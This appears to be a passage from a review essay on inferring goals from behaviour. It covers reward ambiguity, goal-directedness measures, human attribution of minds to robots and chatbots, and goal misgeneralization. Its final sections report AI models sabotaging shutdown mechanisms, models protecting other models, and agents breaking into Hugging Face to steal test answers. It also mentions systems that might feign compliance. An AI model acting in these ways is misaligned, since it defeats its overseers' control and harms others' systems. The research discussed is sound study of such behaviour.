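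*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing someone in more environments may not remove. The ambiguity arises because people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward a person pursues and her planner, which includes all her skills and biases.

They assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and so can predict every action. Even then, any reward is compatible with the behaviour if the observer can choose the planner to suit that reward, because she can always pick a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

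Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations do very well when we judge explanations by simplicity, the natural standard. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed actions whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and follows a routine |
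| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | She does everything for its own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other | She does only what she most dislikes |

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines of code to a program for the person's behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour, because a planner and a reward that together produce the behaviour are themselves such a program. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

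The observer can also reverse a sensible explanation by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner pursue low rewards the way it used to pursue high ones. The reversed explanation produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. She therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a commuter wants to be on time and usually manages it, or wants to be late and almost always fails.

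Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that exactly opposite rewards can explain the same action. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely. Bob has been betting with great confidence, but Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens.

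We could tell these explanations apart by reading Alice's algorithm, if its variable names mean what they seem to mean. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who learns her wishes in this way already assumes a lot about how people think.

The proof about reversed rewards holds for any reasonable programming language, and the main results still hold if one also counts computing time. The second part of the argument is a conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record exactly which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, people will pay more for goods if they have just been thinking of a high number, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to quantify that effect as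 a bias and separate it from a real taste for chocolate.

This part of the argument is open to doubt. The sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, particularly if people's brains contain something like goals and a planner. The argument may also prove too much. One could equally "explain" the history of the universe with initial conditions that list everything that ever happens and laws that do nothing, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

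But the analogy has limits. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour will do for predicting her, but helping her requires knowing which of her actions she would regard as mistakes. The reversed explanation is also still a problem even if the conjecture is false.

People still routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

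The experiments on infants and adults suggest some of these assumptions. One is the principle of efficient action, which restricts the planner in advance and so rules out anyone who systematically does what she most dislikes. Another, on Schachner and Carey's account, is the low prior people give to moving for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that such assumptions do not come from observation is convincing only for observations of other people's behaviour. A person may also know from her own experience what it is like to want something and fail to get it. That knowledge is a reasonable guide to other people, but she would need a separate argument to apply it to something built very differently.

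### Goals that coincide

Even an observer who has the right model of how an agent plans may be unable to tell two goals apart. If a dot always moves to a square, and the square is always at the eastern edge of the screen, each observed move is as probable under "reach the square" as under "reach the eastern edge", so the likelihood ratio is one. An observer who considered the first goal nine times as likely beforehand will still do so after a thousand trials. Her confidence comes entirely from her prior over goals, although she may feel that the thousand trials support it.

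One informative observation can outweigh all of them. Suppose somebody moves the square to the west, and the dot then moves once to the east. If the dot makes the correct move for its goal 95% of the time, this move is 19 times as likely under the second goal as under the first, which makes the second goal about twice as likely overall. Researchers have trained AI agents that learned an unintended goal in this way, and found out only when they changed the situation.

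*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems improve, since a system with other aims may find it useful to appear helpful and compliant. If so, a system with either kind of aim would be expected to pass the test, and a pass barely changes the odds between them. The tester could separate the dot's possible goals just by rearranging the scene, but here she needs a situation in which the system has no reason to hide its aims.

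### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace the choice between agent and device with a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions if she assumes that it has a particular goal. They model the system as a softmax agent, choose the value of beta that fits its behaviour best, and compare the result with random choice:

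goal-directedness = average of [log P(action | best-fitting agent with that goal) − log P(action | random choice)]

For tasks with several decisions, they add up the differences. Their basic example is a mouse in a corridor, with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19. Twenty choices at that rate would favour the goal over chance by about 47 to 1.

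A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could add a minus sign. The sign is easy to determine here, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, because the measure assumes the mouse is roughly competent at whatever it does.

The comparison is only with chance, so the objection to the 38-to-1 verdict applies here too. The mouse example avoids this problem because the cheese changes sides. A mouse that always turned right would score zero for wanting cheese, however reliable its habit. In a task without such variation, a memorized route would score as highly as a planned one.

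MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. The best policy now scored lower for reaching the area, because doing well had become weaker evidence of trying. But when they scored the policy against whichever goal fitted best, the score remained high. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the target area, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal the designers had chosen.

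They also proved that if a system can affect its goal only through some intermediate state, it will seem at least as strongly directed at that state as at the goal. The score therefore cannot distinguish a system's final goal from a means to it. This is sometimes useful, because evidence of a plan for next week should already be visible tomorrow.

The observer also has to decide which outcomes to measure. Every deterministic system is maximally directed at performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If the observer overlooks the outcome the system pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also receive very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

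Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such difficulties are unavoidable and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can divide these goals indefinitely. The available methods also mostly treat a single agent. When two agents try to anticipate each other, the calculations quickly become intractable.

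They are right that a score depends on how the observer has divided up the possible goals, but this does not make the score arbitrary. Once she has specified the goals and the situations, how well each goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact. Changing the situation can also separate many of the finer goals. For example, if there were no cheese, a mouse that was simply hungry would eat something else.

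Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted data points, and other methods might succeed where a simple classifier of raw weights fails. Their better point is that an animal or a machine might reliably reach a goal without representing it anywhere. They support it with a study of mice that found brain activity that tracked an animal's progress through a task.

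In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) give the model a goal, so they don't have to infer one, and measure how fully the model uses its abilities to pursue it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has to build a tall tower of blocks. Random choices would give a tower of 50 centimetres, and the model's separately tested skills would allow 80. If it builds a tower of 65 centimetres, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. A less skilled model can still get full marks if its tower is as tall as its own skills allow.

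This approach separates effort from ability, which Orseau's comparison does not. But it requires an accurate estimate of the model's abilities, since a low score could otherwise mean that the testers had overestimated them. A score above 1 would show that the testers had underestimated the model's abilities. The measure also cannot detect a goal that nobody gave the model.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, describes a test proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates systems for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The test uses the resulting levels as thresholds for managing risk. To rate purpose, it checks whether a system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or when somebody tries to divert it. An observer needs such changes in the situation to tell a goal from a routine.

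The lowest rating for purpose is harder to defend because it combines having no representation of a goal with behaving in a purely reactive way. AlphaGo's network is purely reactive when it plays without search, but an opponent who ignored the goal of winning for that reason would predict its moves badly.

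## How people describe the behaviour of robots and chatbots

Orseau and colleagues' ideal observer weighs a goal description against a mechanical one before choosing. Few people do this with a robot or a chatbot. They say that it wants something or that it just follows its program, and psychologists have tried several ways to find out which description people prefer and when.

It is harder to find out what people mean by "it wants". Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a chair leg, backs off and tries from the other side, and its owner says it wants to get under the table. She could be doing any one of four things without doing the others.

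| What the owner may be doing | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Using "wants" as shorthand | She would happily say instead that its program sends it to floor it hasn't cleaned |
| Predicting it by a goal | She expects it to find another way in if she moves the chair |
| Believing that it has a mind | She says, when somebody asks her seriously, that it has desires |
| Holding it responsible | She blames the machine, and not its maker, when it knocks over a vase |

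A chess player can treat a program as trying to win while denying that it has a mind. Researchers have often failed to distinguish ascribing a goal in this way from ascribing a mind. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed the studies on robots and found that they differed widely in how they described and measured such attribution. Experts from several disciplines found the existing vocabulary inconsistent, so they proposed a shared one in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024).

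Many researchers hold that people can attribute a desire to a robot without believing that it has one. In *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, Datteri (2025) doubts that this makes sense. On his account, attributing a desire to something just is believing that it has the desire, so someone who talks of a robot's desires without believing in them must be doing something else. They may think that something non-mental makes the sentence true, as when "it wants to recharge" means that the battery is low. They may be talking about the robot as they would about a character in a story. Or they may assume the desire to help predict the robot's behaviour, much as people accept a premise for the sake of argument.

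Datteri also quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who knew of no evidence that believing a robot's mental states are real affects how well people predict its behaviour. If it has no effect, we cannot tell from the accuracy of someone's predictions whether they believe the robot has a mind.

### Explanations in people's own words

The simplest method is to ask people why a robot did something. The psychologist Bertram Malle had earlier developed a scheme for sorting explanations of human behaviour, which separates reasons, which cite what somebody wanted or believed, from mere causes, and records whether the speaker used a mental verb. In 2019 Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied it to robots. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite the 2019 work as evidence that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain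 robots as to explain one another. Datteri points out that de Graaf and Malle were not trying to find out whether their participants thought the robots really had mental states.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in Britain about household robots. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot. The robots were a Toyota machine with a gripper arm (scoring 10 out of 100 for human likeness in a standard database), the small humanoid Nao (46) and Nadine, which looks like a woman (97). Participants read ten short statements about the robot's actions and, for each one, wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot, giving 1,800 explanations in total.

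Most explanations of all three robots' behaviour were what Kopecka and Such call anthropomorphic, and people gave more of these explanations for robots that looked more human. Every robot performed the same actions, so the difference was due to looks alone. People mostly described the robots as perceiving, desiring and thinking, and rarely as feeling or choosing between options.

How much this says about robots' minds depends on what counted as anthropomorphic.

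| What a participant wrote | How Kopecka and Such classified it | What it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot wants to look after the user's health" | Anthropomorphic (desire) | A goal, as something the robot wants |
| "To keep the plant healthy" | Anthropomorphic (desire) | A goal |
| "The fridge was empty" | Anthropomorphic (perception) | The situation |
| "The robot noticed the fuel tank was low" | Anthropomorphic (perception) | The situation, as something the robot noticed |
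| "Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks" | Not anthropomorphic (instruction) | The program |

In Gergely and Csibra's terms, "to keep the plant healthy" is a teleological explanation, and "the fridge was empty" gives the circumstance that makes shopping sensible. Kopecka and Such reason that either remark can be true of a robot only if it has a capacity for desire or perception. They may be right, but a person can make the remark without considering whether the robot has that capacity. Kopecka and Such's main result therefore shows that people explain a household robot's behaviour more by goals and circumstances than by its programming, but it is much weaker evidence that people think the robot has a mind.

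The task also encouraged such answers. Participants knew that the robot's job was to help with chores, which largely settles what the goal is. They never saw it move, and could answer from general knowledge, such as why a plant needs water. In a pilot, Kopecka and Such asked how the robot should explain its action, but they switched to "Why did the robot do it?" because some people replied with remarks such as "Try this cafe". They also asked for the explanation people would expect *from the robot*, so somebody who thinks that engineers will make robots talk like people could write "I wanted to help" without believing that the robot wanted anything. The method can detect shorthand and ascribed goals, but it can't distinguish either from a belief that the robot has a mind.

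### Choosing between a mental and a mechanical description

Researchers can avoid some of this by making people choose between descriptions. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019), 106 Italian speakers looked at 34 short picture stories about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Under each story, a slider sat between two sentences, one about iCub's mental states and one about its mechanics. The slider started at 50, and scores ran from 0 at the mechanical sentence to 100 at the mental one.

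The average was 40.7, a mild preference for mechanics. Marchesi and colleagues emphasize that this differs significantly from 0, but it would do so even if people only sometimes preferred the mental sentence or left the slider alone. The spread of the answers is more informative. Average scores for single stories ran from 10 to 78. Within many stories the standard deviation was about 40, whereas answers spread evenly along the slider would give about 29. So people mostly moved the slider well towards one description or the other, and they often disagreed about which.

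People differed in how they tended to describe the robot. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 favoured mechanical descriptions overall and 27 favoured mental ones. Age, sex, education and scores on two tests of inferring other people's mental states did not predict which kind a participant favoured. Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots* describes a later experiment in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 52 volunteers at rest, before they had seen the robot. Differences in these recordings correlated with the descriptions the volunteers later chose, which suggests that the choice depends partly on the observer.

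The published scores also varied with the number of people in the scene. They average 35 in the 21 stories where iCub is alone, 54 in the 11 stories with one person beside it, and 29 in the two stories with two people. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but their analysis tested whether the scores for social scenes rose and fell together from one participant to the next, not whether people chose mental descriptions more often for those scenes. The stories differed in many other ways, so the presence of a person may not be the reason for the higher scores.

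Participants could not choose the description that matters most here, one that gives iCub a goal without saying anything about its mind. They had to choose between sentences such as "iCub was trying to cheat" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment", which *Cosmos* gives as examples of the vocabulary. Many of the mechanical sentences referred to things like calibration or a malfunction. Someone who thinks iCub reached out to get the ball, but has no opinion about its mind, must either credit it with mental states or call the reach a technical event, so the score will misrepresent her view either way.

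Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, makes the related criticism that such questionnaires capture only one part of Dennett's intentional stance. They record whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether people expect it to act rationally, and without that expectation people can't use the beliefs and desires they attribute to it to predict what it will do.

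Marchesi and colleagues could not say whether 40.7 is high or low, because they had no human baseline. They tried to create one, but people found it very strange to read about the calibration of a person's motors, and saw the person in the pictures as robotic. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) avoided this problem by using ratings. Their participants saw either a person or a humanoid robot do the same things, such as bake a fantastic cake or burn one. They rated how intentional, controllable and desirable the behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven types of explanation. According to Marchesi and colleagues' summary, the ratings for robot and human were very similar, but people were less confident about the robot.

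### Ratings of a language model's mind

Asking people directly what a system is capable of comes closest to measuring whether they believe it has a mind. Their answers about chatbots are much more cautious than people's open-ended explanations of robots' behaviour would suggest.

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to rate, from 1 to 7, how much large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have each of 40 mental capacities (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers informally call cognitive, emotional and bodily. Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things and reasoning, averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75, and bodily ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12.

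Despite its name, the emotional group also included "having intentions", "holding beliefs", free will and self-awareness. People rated this group close to the bottom of the scale for a language model, although they were fairly willing to say that the model knows and remembers things. But the cognitive group also included "doing computations", which any computer does, and people say that a calendar app remembers birthdays, so a rating of 4.60 doesn't necessarily mean that they think the model has a mind.

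Before giving their ratings, three quarters of the participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long and based on Dennett's stances. The first presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The remaining participants saw no video.

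| | Companion video | The other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, including intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, which suggests that participants were not simply repeating what they had heard. It also recurred nine months later with 604 new people. But half a point is a modest change, and viewers of the companion video still rated the emotional capacities low.

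The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video. So when people consider the question explicitly, they seem to start near the mechanical end, and a message can move them away from it more easily than further towards it.

Chen and colleagues also found that people's reliance on the models did not always follow their belief that the models had minds. People who had seen the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who had seen the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). In the later experiment, participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system that sometimes contradicted itself. One reply said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the area is closed to diving. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with such replies, even though the video had not changed their ratings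 of the model's mind.

Surveys without an experiment give a broader but vaguer picture. Chen and colleagues cite several in which people credited AI systems with varying degrees of consciousness, or likened them to things as different as tools and genies. Such surveys can show how common an opinion is, but an answer like "somewhat conscious" doesn't show what the person expects the system to do.

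People's behaviour towards a machine can also differ from what they say they believe about it. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and others, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they answered questions about it on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper. Researchers in this tradition regard this politeness as a social reflex that doesn't require a belief that the machine has a mind.

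### Irony from an AI

If someone says she ate fried chicken all day and a friend replies "You ate so healthily!", she will assume the friend is joking, because the reply is false and makes sense only if the friend didn't mean it literally. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) tested whether people infer ironic intent as readily when they think an AI wrote the reply. The 59 participants, all native Mandarin speakers, read identical short dialogues. Thirty believed that both speakers were human, and 29 believed that an AI companion had written the replies.

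Afterwards the participants went back over the dialogues and classified each reply they thought did not fit as ironic, a misunderstanding, merely polite or something else. Each participant had seen 40 ironic replies, so the counts translate into the approximate shares below.

| How people took the ironic replies | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| As irony | 842 (70%) | 634 (55%) |
| As a misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
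| As politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Irony was still the most common reading of the AI's replies. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt the intentional stance towards an AI in part. That is a reasonable description of the first row, but it assumes that participants who chose "misunderstanding" had stopped treating the AI as having a mind. In ordinary speech, misunderstanding a remark means forming a false belief about it. A participant who chose this answer may have thought that the AI was trying to pay a compliment and had got the facts wrong, which ascribes both a goal and a belief. The choice best measures whether people think an AI is skilled enough to be ironic on purpose.

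Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people read. They measured how much more strongly the brain responded to a word such as "healthily" when it was ironic than when it was literal. Between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the word appeared, the difference was 0.62 microvolts for human authors and 0.35 for the AI. Researchers often interpret this late response as the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended. The difference was also smaller for the AI in an earlier response, from 150 to 300 milliseconds (0.21 microvolts against 0.50).

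Rao and colleagues take the weaker late response to the AI as a sign that people ascribed less intention to it. But within the AI group, the response was also weaker in people who considered AI more trustworthy, and the researchers take this to mean that the irony was easier to understand. Both interpretations are possible, and the voltage alone is not enough to distinguish them. The statistics are also less reliable than the tiny p-values suggest, because they come from over 260,000 readings of only 59 people and the analysis did not allow for the possibility that people differ in how strongly they respond to irony.

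Other recordings suggest that readers adjust to what they think an AI is good and bad at. Rao and colleagues describe one experiment in which people reacted less to nonsensical statements and more to grammatical errors when they believed that a language model had written the text, as if they expected it to get facts wrong but grammar right. In a brain-imaging study, people's ratings did not distinguish a chatbot from a human, but a classifier could identify which one they had dealt with from activity in regions involved in thinking about minds. This difference in activity doesn't show that people secretly regard the chatbot as mindless.

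### Prediction, accuracy and blame

Infants in looking-time experiments predict behaviour from a goal, but few studies of adults and machines ask for a prediction. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) is one exception. It adapts a classic test for children in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. To say where Sally will look for it, one has to realize that she still believes it is in the basket. When a robot plays Sally, some adults get the answer wrong. They may think that robots have no beliefs, but they may equally think that the robot has sensors that would track the marble, in which case they have ascribed a true belief to it.

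Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video of a similar scene, in which a man or woman tried to trick a robot called Pepper. While Pepper looked away, the person moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent of viewers explained Pepper's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf consider this a mistake, since robots of this kind arguably cannot represent what other people think. Viewers who made this mistake were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a bargaining task. Economists often see refusing an unfair offer as a way to punish the other side, so these viewers may have been holding the robot to account. But the experimenters did not control which viewers made the mistake, and people inclined to treat robots as persons may both make it and refuse unfair offers.

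Researchers have studied blame separately. Brown University's list of Malle's publications includes studies of whether people blame autonomous vehicles differently from human drivers, and a 2015 paper reporting that people apply different moral norms to robots than to humans. Researchers need to ask about blame directly because measures of how people describe behaviour don't show whom they blame. For example, someone can say that a car swerved to avoid a cyclist and hold the manufacturer responsible for the crash.

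None of the studies described here had people watch a trained AI agent and name its goal, so they don't show how often people would be right. The dots in the maze experiments had no goals of their own, so people's answers could not be checked against a real goal.

### From efficient movement to fluent talk

Infants attribute goals to boxes and balls when these vary their route to reach the same end efficiently. If adults apply the same principle to machines, they should describe a robot as having goals when it finds its way round new obstacles, but not when it repeats a fixed routine, regardless of its appearance. None of the studies described here tested this. Kopecka and Such kept the actions the same and changed the robot's appearance, Chen and colleagues changed what people heard about language models, and Rao and colleagues changed the name on a reply. Marchesi and colleagues varied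 the robot's actions, but used still photographs of unrelated scenes, which don't show the robot choosing a route or responding to an obstacle.

These studies show instead that a face, a five-minute video or a belief about who is talking is enough to change how people describe the same behaviour. This is compatible with the prediction about efficiency. The displays shown to infants deliberately contained few cues, while a robot with a woman's face gives people many more.

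Chatbots are even less like what people see in laboratory studies, because people encounter them mostly through language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that language is a separate reason people see minds in machines. Until recently, only people produced long, apt and original answers, so readers habitually take such answers to express somebody's beliefs and intentions. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it linguistic pareidolia. They think it may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer. Joseph Weizenbaum had already observed people crediting his simple early chatbot ELIZA with understanding. Grammar adds to the effect, because "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same form as a sentence about a person speaking.

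This account explains why people might attribute a mind to a chatbot without seeing it act efficiently, but Chen and colleagues' low ratings for the group containing intentions and beliefs count against a strong version of it. Chatbot users may be able to separate their impression that a chatbot has a mind from their considered opinion. Culture may also matter. Freire and colleagues report a study in which people who believed more strongly that objects have spirits also attributed more mental capacities to robots. This belief was associated with attributing thought to robots among East Asian participants and emotion among Western participants. Each of the experiments above drew on a single country or language group, so their averages may not hold elsewhere.

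It is hard to tell what takes effort for a chatbot. AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer offer a better test of the prediction about efficiency, because they take visible steps and meet obstacles. An experimenter could show people an agent booking a train ticket, then block the website it uses. Some viewers would see the agent try another site, and others would see it repeat the same clicks. Both groups would then say whether it was following a routine, pursuing a goal or acting on a belief, and predict what it would do next.

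Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) built a platform that could serve as a starting point for testing the link with the infant experiments. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* describes the platform, which shows a simulated robot that looks nothing like a person and describes its behaviour in mental, teleological or mechanical terms. The teleological descriptions give the robot a goal without a mind, an option missing from Marchesi and colleagues' slider. The platform was designed to vary the wording while the behaviour stays the same, so researchers testing the link would have to vary the behaviour and keep the wording the same.

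## AI systems whose behaviour invited a mistaken or disputed goal

Researchers who ascribe a goal to a trained AI agent can change its situation and see whether that goal still predicts what it does.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it. They rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which they always placed at the right-hand end. The trained agent skilfully reached the end of each level, and an observer would have said it wanted the coin.

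The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had wandered aimlessly or got stuck, they would have said that its skills had failed to transfer to the new situation.

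An observer who concluded that the agent was seeking the coin had not considered that its goal might be to reach the right-hand end. Both goals required the same moves in every training level, so watching more training levels would not have helped her tell them apart.

An observer who moves the coin needs to look at more than how often the agent gets it, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way. In a repeat of the experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

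Small changes in training can change the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

### Right, but to where?

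"It wants to reach the end" was also a guess, since the agent might have been heading for the wall there. The network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect and so guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. Someone who had looked inside the network and seen this might have concluded that the agent wanted the wall.

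Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. So the critic was a poor guide to what the agent would do. The agent was more flexible than a fixed routine, but "keep going right" is an odd sort of goal because it has no end state.

In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means of opening chests, which an observer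 could not have known while keys were scarce.

Langosco and colleagues also used Orseau's comparison of agents with devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. They tested two policies in a small grid world: one that kept going to where its target used to be, and one that had memorized a route and moved at random once it left that route. The method gave the first policy a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and the second about 0.07. It worked because the list of possible goals included every accessible square, and so could not omit the right one. They accept that in much larger environments such a list is hard to draw up and the calculation is hard to carry out.

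### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. We would call this self-preservation in a person, and many people drew the same conclusion about the models.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a check by the company's interpretability team. The team noticed that the user had asked the model both to finish the maths and to allow the shutdown, which was impossible. The model might therefore resist shutdown just to complete its task. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions, with 1,000 episodes for each version.

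| What the model was told | How often it went straight ahead with the shutdown |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown might come and that it must allow it | 84% |
| That allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

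The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts by the model to save its work or submit its answers early, so the first figure, 93%, does not show how often it sabotaged the shutdown. They also found that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the clearer instructions told it how to comply as well as what took priority.

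When the model failed to comply despite the warning in the second version, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. The last row fits this explanation well. A model that valued its own survival would have had the same reason to resist after finishing the maths as before, but this model no longer resisted. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every episode when the instructions were clear or the task was already complete.

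These results do not rule out a weak preference for survival that gives way to a clear instruction. The model may also never have treated the shutdown message as a real threat. It raised the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the episodes in which it failed to comply in the first version, and in 89% of such episodes in the second. Its resistance and its calm acceptance of being wiped are therefore both poor evidence about whether it has a wish to survive. Google DeepMind concludes that the environment is too noisy to measure a preference for survival.

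Palisade's later work supports part of this account. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, and the wording of the instructions greatly affected how often they did so.

But clearer wording did not eliminate the resistance in Palisade's tests. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than the ones Google DeepMind had written. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before anything the user writes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only need to know which instruction takes priority, since developers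 normally use the system prompt for rules that should hold throughout.

The two groups largely agree that the models were trying to finish their task, but how worrying this is remains in dispute. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. One reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that the experiments showed this reasoning, and that the models merely gave more weight to explicit instructions. The reader added that developers can forbid one unwanted means after another but will not think of all of them.

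One of the investigators replied that the thought "if I am shut down, I can't finish this task" is enough to explain the results, and is much narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation. The reader answered that the general danger is this same narrow thought, repeated across many tasks by systems that think harder.

Both of them can accept that the model resists shutdown as a means to finishing the maths. They disagree about what it would do with other tasks and with instructions that don't mention shutdown. The original inference went wrong because observers mistook an aim that depended on one unfinished task for a lasting one.

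A newer finding has the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how humans protect one another, might be averse to harming other agents in general, or might have something like solidarity with other AIs. An experimenter can't distinguish the last two explanations by only watching models protect other models, because they differ in whether the behaviour should extend to people, as a general aversion to harm should and solidarity with AIs need not.

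### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal the test's solutions. Most people would have guessed the same, just as they would assume that a student who breaks into an examiner's office wants the answers.

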